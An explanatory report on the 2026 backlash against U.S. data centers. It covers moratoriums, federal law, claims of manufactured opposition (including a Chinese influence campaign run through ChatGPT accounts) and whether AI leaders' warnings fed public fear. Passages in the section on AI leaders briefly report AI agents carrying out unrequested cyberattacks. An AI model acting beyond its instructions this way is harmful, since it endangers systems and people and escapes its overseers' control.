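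A single large project could change how much construction the opponents delay. Li and Li reported in *Trump's midterm drubbing demonstrates the power of data center opponents* that Morgan Stanley thinks Acton's victory creates a significant risk of delay in Ohio, including for a 10 GW project that involves Nvidia. That project is more than three times as large as the capacity expected to be delayed in Texas, though Acton's conditions would give its developers a way to proceed.

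Opponents have also succeeded without help from a governor. Data Center Watch found that local opposition disrupted at least 120 proposals worth nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026. Amazon dropped plans for four data centers in Northern Virginia after a public outcry, and builders will put housing on the land instead. Residents stopped that project for good, but total construction nationwide falls only if Amazon doesn't build the same capacity somewhere else.

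### Why the effect could be small

Analysts at the bank HSBC suggested that developers might move from Texas to other states. States with no new regulator or statewide pause, led by Virginia, Pennsylvania, Arizona and Indiana, account for about half of the capacity that Rystad Energy expects but that is not yet under construction. Moving still takes time, because a developer must find land and electricity again, and electricity is often harder to get.

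HSBC also thought most states might choose closer oversight rather than moratoriums. Barkin and colleagues were much less worried about candidates who wanted conditions than about those who wanted pauses. They calculated that if the less restrictive candidate had won every governor's race, the capacity in states with a pro-pause governor would have been 5.7 GW instead of about 30 GW. They had also found in September that only 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW in places with local restrictions faced a delay. Most of the other projects had legal protection or didn't need the affected approval until after the pause.

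Sites that already have permits should also gain value, as Art Hogan expected of the hyperscalers' existing data centers. J.P. Morgan's analysts expect approved projects to have "a significant advantage," and the National Law Review notes that existing data centers may be able to charge higher rents. These gains mainly help investors, but higher rents would also help developers pay for grid upgrades and other requirements that states impose.

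### Federal action and the president

Congress has made data centers pay more while making them easier to build. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the president signed on December 3, charges them for grid upgrades, like the measure the House passed 417–3 in September. The act also speeds up federal approval of power plants, pipelines and transmission lines. The House passed it by only 249 to 176, according to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026). Most Democrats voted no, many because of its effects on environmental protection.

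The law directs the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to rewrite transmission prices for large data centers, Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026) reported. Grid Strategies, a consultancy, estimates that data centers will pay about $35 billion extra over a decade, according to UPR's *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026). That comes to $3.5 billion a year, which is unlikely to discourage the largest technology companies because it is about half a percent of what they planned to spend in 2026.

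Developers get a lot in return. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that criticizes the law, lists the benefits in *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers*. A project can now displace up to 2 acres of streams and wetlands without an individual permit, four times the old limit. A skipped environmental review is no longer grounds for a judge to halt a project on public land, where the administration is considering about 35 data centers. But none of these provisions requires a town to rezone a field or Texas to approve a grid connection, so a data center with every federal permit could still be waiting for state or local approval.

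The president has resisted stronger limits. In September he wrote that the only "guardrails" AI needed were a strong and smart president, according to Formosa Deportiva. His tone toward communities has since softened, and on October 21 he suggested that developers pay them a "dividend." Three days after the election, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett said there was "plenty of room" for data centers to keep growing, and reportedly added that communities should decide. Freedom Bunker could not find a recording of the second remark (*Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide*, 2026).

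A federal moratorium is very unlikely while Trump is president. Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had campaigned for one. That is less than a tenth of Congress, and Trump could veto any bill they passed.

### What companies have offered

On November 5 OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centers and asked governments for "clear rules." Amazon and Google have begun to drop nondisclosure agreements, and some developers offer credits toward household electric bills, according to Barkin and colleagues. The president said in his State of the Union address that technology companies had agreed to pay more of the costs they impose on utilities.

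These offers overlap with what Hinojosa and Acton have demanded, which makes a settlement more likely. They are also much cheaper for a large company than a year's delay. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise when public attention fades, and residents have little way to enforce it, so the governors-elect have good reason to want the same terms in law.

The industry still opposes moratoriums. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, said he expected the winners to try to keep their promises, but warned that their communities could lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies.

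### State and local action since the election

When four Democratic legislators in New Mexico proposed a statewide data center moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival." By December lawmakers were drafting one that could last 18 months, and Governor-elect Deb Haaland had promised to pause new large projects by executive order on her first day, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Nathan Small, an early supporter of a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI, now backs a moratorium too. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the original four, worries that new supporters like him will weaken the rules that follow.

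In Wisconsin, Crowley's first ideas after winning were milder than his campaign promise. He talked about making developers disclose their water and energy use, requiring community support and protecting other customers from energy costs. In Indianapolis, a city-county council committee voted 11–2 on November 9 to recommend rejecting about $113 million in tax breaks for a data center. The full council still has to vote.

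Arizona's Democrats, who have won full control of the state government for the first time in 60 years, plan to consider a moratorium in January. Attorney General Kris Mayes also wants to use nuisance and antitrust laws against data centers. Her office is still studying whether a moratorium would require the state to compensate landowners under Proposition 207. If Arizona imposes one, developers leaving Texas will have one fewer large market to move to.

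## Is much of the opposition manufactured?

Little of the opposition to data centers appears to be fake. Chinese operators have covertly campaigned against data centers, but the campaigns that researchers have exposed reached almost nobody. There is also little evidence for claims that foreign money funds local opposition groups. Politicians and advocacy groups spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the issue in 2026, but many of the voters they addressed already disliked data centers.

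### Three meanings of "manufactured"

Trump Jr. said that "a lot of" the opposition "is manufactured," but neither Lotz nor Stan reported any explanation of what he meant. People in this debate use the word in at least three ways.

Some people who call the opposition manufactured mean that it is astroturfing. To prove that, they would need records of payments to supposed volunteers, or evidence that a local group concealed its real funder. Open help from a national environmental group isn't astroturfing, because residents can see who is providing it.

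Others mean a foreign influence operation, in which people working for another country pose as Americans or secretly finance them. To prove this, investigators have to trace the accounts or the money abroad. They also need evidence that the operation reached Americans, since a foreign government can pay for many posts that nobody reads.

"Manufactured" can also describe a sincere concern that politicians, advocacy groups and the press have amplified. Evidence of amplification is easy to find in advertising records, but it is much harder to show how many people would have felt differently without it. The word is harsh when used this way, because it would also apply to nearly every major campaign issue and to the industry's own advertising.

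### What the president and Sacks have alleged

On August 31, President Trump blamed the communities themselves, writing that the only reason to refuse data centers was a wish to end up "backwards and poor." The post frustrated some of his own followers, Basu reported. On September 14 he wrote, "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," in a post quoted by Formosa Deportiva. He promised that "brilliantly run Destructive Forces" would not stop either one while he was president, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*.

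He was mostly reacting to warnings from inside the industry that AI could destroy humanity, which he called a "hoax" and attributed to Democrats. But he blamed one group for both those warnings and the local disputes. In a post carried by The Daily Beast, he wrote that the people who say that AI will destroy the world and that data centers are bad for a neighborhood are "the same people" who warned about climate change. His posts offered little evidence of a conspiracy. He did ask when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. That is a reasonable question about the motives of AI executives, but it has no bearing on local objections, such as a rancher's worry about his well.

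David Sacks made a more specific accusation in November 2025, when he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Fortune, 2025). He meant a network of think tanks and nonprofits with wealthy donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often worry about AI. The donors he meant included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2026 Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop," or psychological operation, tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). That month he also called the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI political theater manufactured by advocacy groups and the press.

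Sacks is partly right, since rich donors do fund organizations that warn about AI. But his accusation is about fear of AI, and that fear doesn't explain the recent rise in opposition to data centers well. In the Annenberg surveys, that opposition grew while expectations of AI hardly changed.

### Chinese campaigns against data centers

Pro-AI groups were already blaming China for resistance to U.S. data centers in early June, when they told Axios that they had tracked a barrage of posts they believed came from bots (*China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, 2026). Days later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gave them some support. It describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI had banned and whose activity it named the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese, hid their location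 and posed as Americans. OpenAI thinks they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

The operators tied their material to real news. In one case they used a regional newspaper's report on a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand is high. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips and short comments that blamed data centers for rising prices and claimed that ordinary households would pay. Accounts that were probably fake posted this material on X next to links to genuine articles. The operators had also studied how to build believable everyday personas on Facebook, keep backup accounts and buy advertisements.

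OpenAI found no evidence of "meaningful breakout," which means the posts did not spread much beyond the operators' own accounts. "The debate existed already," said Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations.

On August 27, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which roughly 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy policy. Yet Axios headlined its story *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), although the article itself called organic opposition "very real." X may not have found a second campaign, because its sample posts included the same illustrations that OpenAI had published in June, according to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*.

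X disclosed little about how many people saw the posts. Renée DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, reconstructed some of the activity and found essentially no audience. DiResta, who used to analyze such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, thinks this result is typical and writes that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact. She and her colleagues studied six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the 2022 midterms on Twitter. The networks produced 705,864 tweets, and 84% of them got no likes. One did attract more than 31,000 likes, replies and other responses, so an operation like this can occasionally get lucky.

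OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns X, both need data centers and would benefit if the public blamed China for the opposition. OpenAI's conclusion that the campaign failed is more credible because it runs against that interest. An industry analyst quoted in *OpenAI’s China-linked ChatGPT accounts claim lacks evidence*, an article in the Chinese state outlet Global Times, used the same conclusion to argue that the whole accusation was baseless. That argument is weak because a campaign can exist and still fail.

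Researchers can only measure the operations they discover, and the best-hidden ones might be the most effective. Linvill told NPR that he couldn't rule out secret Chinese payments to influencers, but he doubted that China needed such payments, because the people discussing data centers were "real people with real passions."

### The search for foreign money

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum claimed in May that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money," meaning political spending by undisclosed donors. An NPR investigation, *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Michigan Public, 2026), found little to support this theory.

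Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor, made the most detailed accusation. He is backing Stratos, a Utah data center that was going to cover about twice the area of Manhattan. After a local council approved it in early May, he claimed on Fox News that his team had studied internet addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government. He named a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a political consultancy, Elevate Strategies, and both denied the accusation.

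According to the nonprofit's communications director, O'Leary had alleged that millions of dollars in Chinese money were involved. The nonprofit's tax documents list revenue of about $200,000 for 2024, roughly what it had collected each year for a decade. They don't settle the matter, because they cover a period well before the council's vote. But O'Leary's evidence is doubtful. DiResta explains that generally only the platform can see the internet addresses behind social media accounts. An address in Utah would also normally point to somebody in Utah. O'Leary didn't answer NPR's questions.

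The nonprofit sued on behalf of five county residents who say officials failed to consult them properly. This is organized opposition, but it is ordinary advocacy by a named group for people who live near the site.

In June, Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign involvement in the opposition. His letter cited reports by Power the Future, a right-leaning group, and the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which advocates for the cryptocurrency industry. The institute alleged that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists with Chinese backing were working together against data centers.

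Much of the evidence that the opposition is manufactured concerns foreign donors' grants to American environmental groups. Those groups typically devote only a small fraction of their resources to data centers, according to Raw Story's *'Gaslighting 101'*. A grant for other work could free up money to fight data centers, but the accusers would have to show that the groups spent a significant amount on that fight. A $460,000 donation to a Utah political committee actually supported a Senate candidate in 2022. The Wyss Foundation, one of the funders that the institute criticized, called the reports "false, misleading."

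The evidence about Chinese state media is no better. The institute cited stories about the protests and rising energy costs, subjects that American outlets have covered many times, according to *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, a Wired article reposted by the University of Georgia. Linvill thinks state media are much more interested in promoting China's own data centers.

Guthrie's letter also cited an estimate that opponents had delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia. If the estimate is right, the opposition there is effective, but the figure isn't evidence of who organized it.

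### Local campaigns

More than half of the November ballot measures began as citizen initiatives, according to a story by the news site Capital B that Mother Jones republished. In an initiative, residents draft a proposal and collect enough signatures from registered voters to put it on the ballot. A bot farm can't supply those signatures, but an outside group could pay people to collect them, so the number of initiatives doesn't prove that every campaign was spontaneous. Such payments would normally appear in campaign finance reports, which would be much better evidence of astroturfing than anything the accusers have produced so far.

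Elected officials put the other measures on the ballot. Some may have been responding to residents, and others may have wanted voters to make an awkward decision for them.

Some of the local movements are also older than the 2026 campaign. Capital B traces much of the national opposition to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution challenged the pollution from Musk's xAI data center and the lack of public oversight. In Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80% of voters chose restrictions, Black and Latino residents had long fought pollution from warehouses and trucks, so they already had reason to distrust a large industrial project. Nationally, opponents were blocking and delaying projects more than a year and a half before the midterms.

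The opposition also crosses party lines. In a summer survey by the Associated Press and two University of Chicago research groups, most Democrats and most Republicans supported limiting the number of new data centers, WFTV reported. Jim Prosser, a Silicon Valley communications consultant, told Axios that if Greg Abbott, a Republican governor, and Kathy Hochul, a Democratic one, agree on something, "it's probably not a Chinese psyop."

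Agreement between the parties makes it hard to believe that Democrats invented the issue, though it doesn't rule out a foreign operation, which could target both. In Utah, where Republicans dominate the legislature, the president of the state Senate was among those who raised concerns about Stratos. O'Leary agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its original size.

Ben Green, who studies technology and politics at the University of Michigan, suggests that anyone who doubts the opposition is real attend a town hall meeting, as Hindi reported for the university. That is a good way to check whether opponents exist but a worse way to estimate their number, since the angriest residents are the most likely to turn up.

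### Campaign spending

The best evidence for Trump Jr.'s claim is spending on television ads. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact reported by ABC News. Democrats outspent Republicans on these ads by more than three to one.

The total presumably includes the full cost of an ad even if it mentions data centers in one sentence and spends the rest on grocery prices. The party split doesn't show how much money went to each side of the argument, because some Republicans, such as Tom Tiffany in Wisconsin, ran ads against data centers too.

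The opposition also came before most of the advertising. Gallup had found a large majority opposed in March, and campaigns usually do most of their advertising in the fall. Candidates choose their issues largely by studying what voters already dislike. The ads probably made the issue more prominent, but they can't have created the majority Gallup found.

AI companies and their allies also spent large sums. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes an industry super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts. By November 2025 its nonprofit arm was running ads for AI standards that would let American companies win. In August 2026 Build American AI, an advocacy group linked to the super PAC Leading the Future, had $50 million ready to spend on defending data centers. The table compares the main published figures.

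| Spender | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigns, both parties | More than $380 million | Television ads that mentioned data centers | ABC News |
| Elon Musk | $474 million | Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates | Mother Jones |
| Build American AI | $50 million available in August | Defense of data centers in key states | Basu |
| League of Conservation Voters | $300,000 | Digital ads against a pro-data center Republican in Alabama | Mother Jones |

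Musk gave $474 million, more than all the campaigns together spent on ads mentioning data centers and more than any individual had previously contributed in one election cycle. But most of the candidates he helped had many other positions, so the total measures his support for the Republican side better than his spending on AI. Other industry money went to both sides. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman gave tens of millions of dollars to a pro-Trump super PAC and the president's inaugural committee. But the wider communications and electronics sector sent about two-thirds of its political money to Democrats, according to federal filings compiled by OpenSecrets, which tracks political spending. In California, Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to state legislative races.

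Build American AI planned to start its advertising campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Voters in all three states then chose local limits, including in all 21 of Ohio's ballot measures. The results might have been worse for the industry without the campaign, but they suggest that advertising doesn't easily create opinions that voters don't already lean toward. That also counts against the idea that advertising created the opposition.

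### Did the industry outspend local campaigns 100 to 1?

Data Center Resistance, an advocacy group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent citizens' campaigns by about 100 to 1 while trying to block the ballot measures. "They had the money, but we had the people," its director, Ed FitzGerald, told Capital B. The article cites no filings to support the ratio.

Checking the ratio would take a lot of work because the measures were spread across 10 states, and local campaigns often report their spending to a county or city office. Some may have spent too little to file a report. The answer would also depend on which industry spending counts. If Build American AI spent its whole $50 million and all of it counted as opposition to the measures, the citizens' campaigns would need to have spent $500,000 in total for the ratio to be correct. That is about $12,000 for each of the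 41 measures, which is believable for a small-town campaign. But much of the $50 million could have gone to general advertising that never mentioned a measure, and without that spending the ratio might be far lower.

The claim could be roughly true under a generous definition, but it is unproven. The exact ratio matters less than whether either side received money from undisclosed outsiders, which would be evidence of astroturfing on that side.

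### How a campaign can amplify a real concern

Trump Jr. qualified his claim by adding that being manufactured "doesn't mean it's not real." If he meant amplified, he was right.

Suppose that 600 of a town's 1,000 voters oppose data centers, but only 100 of them care enough to choose a candidate on that basis. A campaign then runs ads about electric bills that change nobody's opinion of data centers but persuade another 150 opponents that the issue matters enough to decide their vote. A poll would still find 60% opposed, but the number of votes at stake would have risen from 100 to 250. Political scientists call this priming.

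Priming may help explain why so many midterm voters considered data centers important. It can't explain why total opposition also rose in 2026. Some people changed their minds or formed an opinion for the first time. They could have been responding to political ads, but also to news coverage, a higher electric bill or a data center proposed for their own town.

People are often concerned about data centers before organizers raise the issue. Jamil Davis, who works for the group Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Capital B that organizers have to ask people about their problems before asking for their votes. He said utility bills and data centers came up "almost every time." Davis has an interest in presenting the movement as spontaneous, but his account matches the polls.

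Developers have a reason to change their projects if they think the opposition is real, but will look for its backers if they think it is fake. Some people who suspect a manufactured campaign have also responded to the objections. Gavin Baker, a fund manager, said on Sacks's podcast that there might be a Chinese-funded campaign. In August he published a six-part case for data centers that addressed water, taxes, jobs, power, the environment and the benefits to towns. He also proposed requiring new data centers to use closed-loop cooling and recycled water, which would not stop a Chinese-funded campaign but might satisfy neighbors.

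A vote has the same legal effect whatever persuaded people to cast it. The 25-megawatt cap in Sunbury, Ohio, applies to developers whether its supporters got the idea from a neighbor, a Democratic ad or a cartoon drawn by ChatGPT. Officials can reject a petition with forged signatures, but neither they nor a court will ask voters who persuaded them. The source of the opposition could matter more to how long it lasts. Concern that depends on television ads may fade after an election, while people worried about their electric bills will be reminded of them every month.

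## Have AI company leaders made the opposition worse?

AI company leaders have probably made some people more afraid of AI, but their statements seem to explain little of the growing opposition to data centers. Most of the increase in opposition shown in polls came before September 2026, when three of the industry's best-known leaders called for AI development to slow down. Americans also generally doubt that the companies will manage AI responsibly on their own, and new wording can't easily fix that.

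### Promises and warnings

In Lotz's account, Trump Jr.'s caricature of the founders has them expecting people to be thrilled that AI will rule the world. It combines two messages that could alienate people for different reasons. One is the promise that AI will transform the economy, which may attract investors but also implies that many people will lose their jobs. The other is the warning that AI could escape human control or help terrorists build weapons.

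In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and create "a world of abundance." He had also said earlier that year that AI would disrupt the job market in an "unusually painful" way, according to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted in June 2025 that whole classes of jobs would disappear while the world grew much richer. That November, Elon Musk said work would be optional within 10 to 20 years.

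The warnings became more urgent during 2026. In January, Amodei published a 38-page essay on the "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage, Axios reported. On September 11, he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He worried that companies were starting to use AI to build better AI, and that AI agents in a recent experiment had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He wrote that more powerful agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

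*Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei the same day. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." Amodei wanted agreed limits on the pace of progress and outside evaluators inside the companies, but he did not ask for a halt to AI development.

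Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), was more reassuring. He argued that the size of the risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. He wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei published the essay on November 30, so it can't have influenced the midterms or Trump Jr.'s remark.

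None of these statements quite fits the caricature. Amodei wants people to be excited about cures and worried about losing control, and he doesn't ask anyone to welcome being ruled by AI. But he has linked his grander predictions to data centers, which gives people who dislike those predictions a reason to object to the buildings. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he and the podcaster Patel discussed his expectation of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years.

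### Do such messages change opinions?

A persuasive speaker can make an audience more worried about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and two-sided conversation about existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The audience's median estimate of that risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. People who had known least about the subject changed their estimates the most.

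That audience was unusual, though. Half of the respondents put the risk at 50% or more before the talk, and people who spend an evening on the subject are presumably easier to persuade than those who see a headline about it. Some may also have given the answer they thought the hosts wanted. And someone can leave such a talk afraid of AI without having formed an opinion about a nearby data center.

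Random assignment avoids some of these problems. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered questions about AI, read one of five briefing packets chosen at random, and answered again. Two packets covered chatbot-style language models and two covered recommendation systems. In each pair, one packet used language that made the systems sound human and the other did not. The fifth packet, called "Doomsday," contained articles about severe risks to society.

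Because people are randomly assigned what to read, researchers can compare the groups' changes directly. Suppose opposition to data centers rose by 8 percentage points among people who read a warning and by 2 points among people who read something neutral. The warning would then account for about 6 points. No published experiment seems to have tested AI executives' statements this way with a question about data centers, so the evidence on Trump Jr.'s complaint is still indirect.

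### The timing

If the September warnings had turned many people against data centers, opposition should have jumped afterward. The table compares results from three pollsters who asked about local data centers more than once in 2026.

| Poll | Earlier result | Later result | Change | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 51% opposed in February | 75% in mid-August | +24 points | Before the September 11 call |
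| Annenberg | 49% in the spring | 61% in June and July | +12 points | Before the call |
| Quinnipiac | 65% in mid-March | 73% on September 24–27 | +8 points | Six months, including two weeks after the call |

Only one comparison includes the weeks after the call, and it shows the smallest increase. Quinnipiac's March figure comes from Birnbaum, and the September figure from Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The two surveys had margins of error of 3.3 and 3.8 points, so the margin for the change between them is about 5 points. So opposition probably grew, but it could have done so at any time in those six months.

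The timing doesn't rule out an effect from earlier statements, since Amodei's January essay appeared shortly before Heatmap's 24-point jump. But the Annenberg surveys suggest that growing fear of AI was not the cause, and opponents mostly mention electricity costs, water use and noise, which Amodei, Altman and Musk don't usually warn about.

AI company leaders' promises of sweeping change may have increased opposition more than their warnings of catastrophe. In March, 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year earlier. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, while 33% saw a high risk of it causing human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who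 expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects.

Even these figures can't show how much the executives contributed. A worker who has watched a chatbot draft her reports can worry about what it might do to her job without hearing a warning from Altman. In the October poll, the most common fear was that AI would hack secure computer systems, which 73% called a high risk. AI agents had already carried out cyberattacks by then, so people may have been reacting to those incidents rather than to essays about them.

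### Trust in the companies

The CBS survey, which YouGov conducted with 2,051 adults on September 16–18, found that people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, because most thought the country needed it to compete with China. They wanted development to slow, with the government and the companies sharing responsibility. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 71% of respondents said they were more likely to support a candidate who favored stricter AI safeguards, according to NOWnews' *川普高調替AI改名「超級智慧」*.

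These preferences are close to what Amodei proposed that month. His warning may have encouraged them, since both polls came within about two weeks of it, but it hardly put him at odds with the public. Any support he lost by calling for a slowdown more likely came from investors and politicians who want AI to move faster.

The companies' own conduct gives people a reason to distrust them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay, and xAI had raised $20 billion for more infrastructure. A resident who hears that AI is advancing too quickly may reasonably ask why her county should rush to approve a data center that speeds it up. The executives can answer that safer AI also requires computing power, or that a rival would build the data center instead, but she would have to trust them to accept either answer.

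### Better wording or better terms

The industry partly accepts that it has a communication problem. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the industry "needs to do more to develop that trust with local communities." He also argued that data centers could help with voters' economic worries, implying that many opponents have misunderstood what they would gain.

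Other people in the industry blame the warnings. Jensen Huang of Nvidia accused people who voice worries about AI of having a "God complex," according to The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026). The fund manager Brad Gerstner complained of "hyperbolic scare tactics" in CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* and suspected a political agenda behind them. Amodei made a milder version of the same criticism in his January essay, where he advised against "doomerism" and objected to people who described AI's dangers in language that sounded like religion or science fiction.

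Subodha Kumar, who studies business analytics at Temple University, thinks the companies' actions caused some of the backlash. He told the Journal-Constitution that they put fast expansion and profit ahead of relations with the communities where they build. Brionté McCorkle of Georgia Conservation Voters said that voters see billionaires making money while they themselves struggle to pay their bills. More tact from founders would not change their wealth or voters' electric bills. OpenAI's commitments after the election responded to this kind of objection, because they changed what the company offered as well as how it spoke.

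Differences between counties' election results offer some support for Kumar and McCorkle. Humans First, the conservative group that wants AI regulation, found that voters in counties with large data center projects shifted further left in the midterms than voters elsewhere. In 28 such counties in Georgia, the shift was 3.3 points greater than the median. People everywhere hear the same founders, so the founders' statements alone can't explain why some counties moved more than others. But data centers often go to fast-growing places whose politics may have been changing anyway, and a nearby project could make residents pay more attention to what the founders say.

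### Should leaders warn the public anyway?

Even if the warnings do reduce support for the industry, that may be a poor reason to withhold them. A company that believes its drug has dangerous side effects has to tell patients, even if sales suffer. Amodei took a similar position on AI in September, when he wrote that Anthropic tries to inform the public about the risks even when critics accuse it of hype or of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors.

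Some critics think Amodei is still too gentle. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, argued that Amodei's attack on "doomerism" discourages people from speaking plainly about a technology that might kill everyone. After the November essay, he wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it was frustrating that Amodei feels obliged to open with stories about AI's great potential. Mowshowitz dislikes this optimism because it makes the danger sound manageable, while Trump Jr. dislikes it because it puts people off.

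The harder objection to answer is that the leaders keep building what they warn about. Amodei answers that if careful companies stopped, the public would lose the benefits or authoritarian governments would get the technology first. He may be right, but he is asking people to accept a danger from the same company that warns them about it.

Politicians have also cited the warnings. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, used the developers' own statements that AI might be outrunning its safeguards to criticize the president for letting them police themselves. A warning can strengthen the opposition even if it frightens nobody new, because critics can quote the industry. Anyone who thinks the leaders owe the public a warning would presumably count that as a benefit.

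### Renaming AI

President Trump has tried to solve the communication problem by renaming the technology. On September 29 he signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" on their websites and in their letters and reports. The requirement does not apply to private businesses. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed a separate accord that day. The president called the accord "morally binding," while House Speaker Mike Johnson described its contents as voluntary commitments.

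Hindustan Times reported that the change was meant to improve public perceptions of AI. The order, which Trump Jr.'s father signed, gives a different reason, that the new name better reflects the technology's abilities and the "limitless opportunities" it creates. The order comes closer to Trump Jr.'s caricature than any other official statement on AI that autumn.

The name "super intelligence" has not caught on widely. U.S. searches for it roughly tripled at one point before interest settled down, according to TechRadar's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*. But CNN's chief data analyst, Harry Enten, found in a month of Google data that people in all 50 states still searched for "artificial intelligence" more often. Only about one in 12 online posts about AI by Republican politicians used the new term, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do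 Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

The clearest effect may be confusion. The Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, and it now calls the technology "Super Intelligence," with a note giving the old name. In the survey that ended on November 1, 13.9% of businesses said they did not know, up from 9.6% in the previous survey. The share answering "no" fell by 3.9 points and the share answering "yes" by 0.4, so if the new name caused the change, it mostly confused businesses that would otherwise have said no. The bureau has not explained the increase, and it is unclear exactly when the new wording began.

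Enten thinks the name could backfire. A September CNN poll found that 88% of Americans were worried about AI becoming smarter than humans, according to The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*. Technologists call such an AI "superintelligence". Public First found that only 23% of Americans thought trying to create one was a good idea, and that 44% hadn't known it was a goal of the leading AI companies, though some of them may have since learned this from the order.

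There is no good evidence yet that the name has changed anyone's opinion of AI. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, taken after the order, 57% said AI was bad for society and about two-thirds opposed building new data centers in the country. A pollster could test the name's effect by asking half of a sample about an "AI data center" and the other half about an "SI data center."
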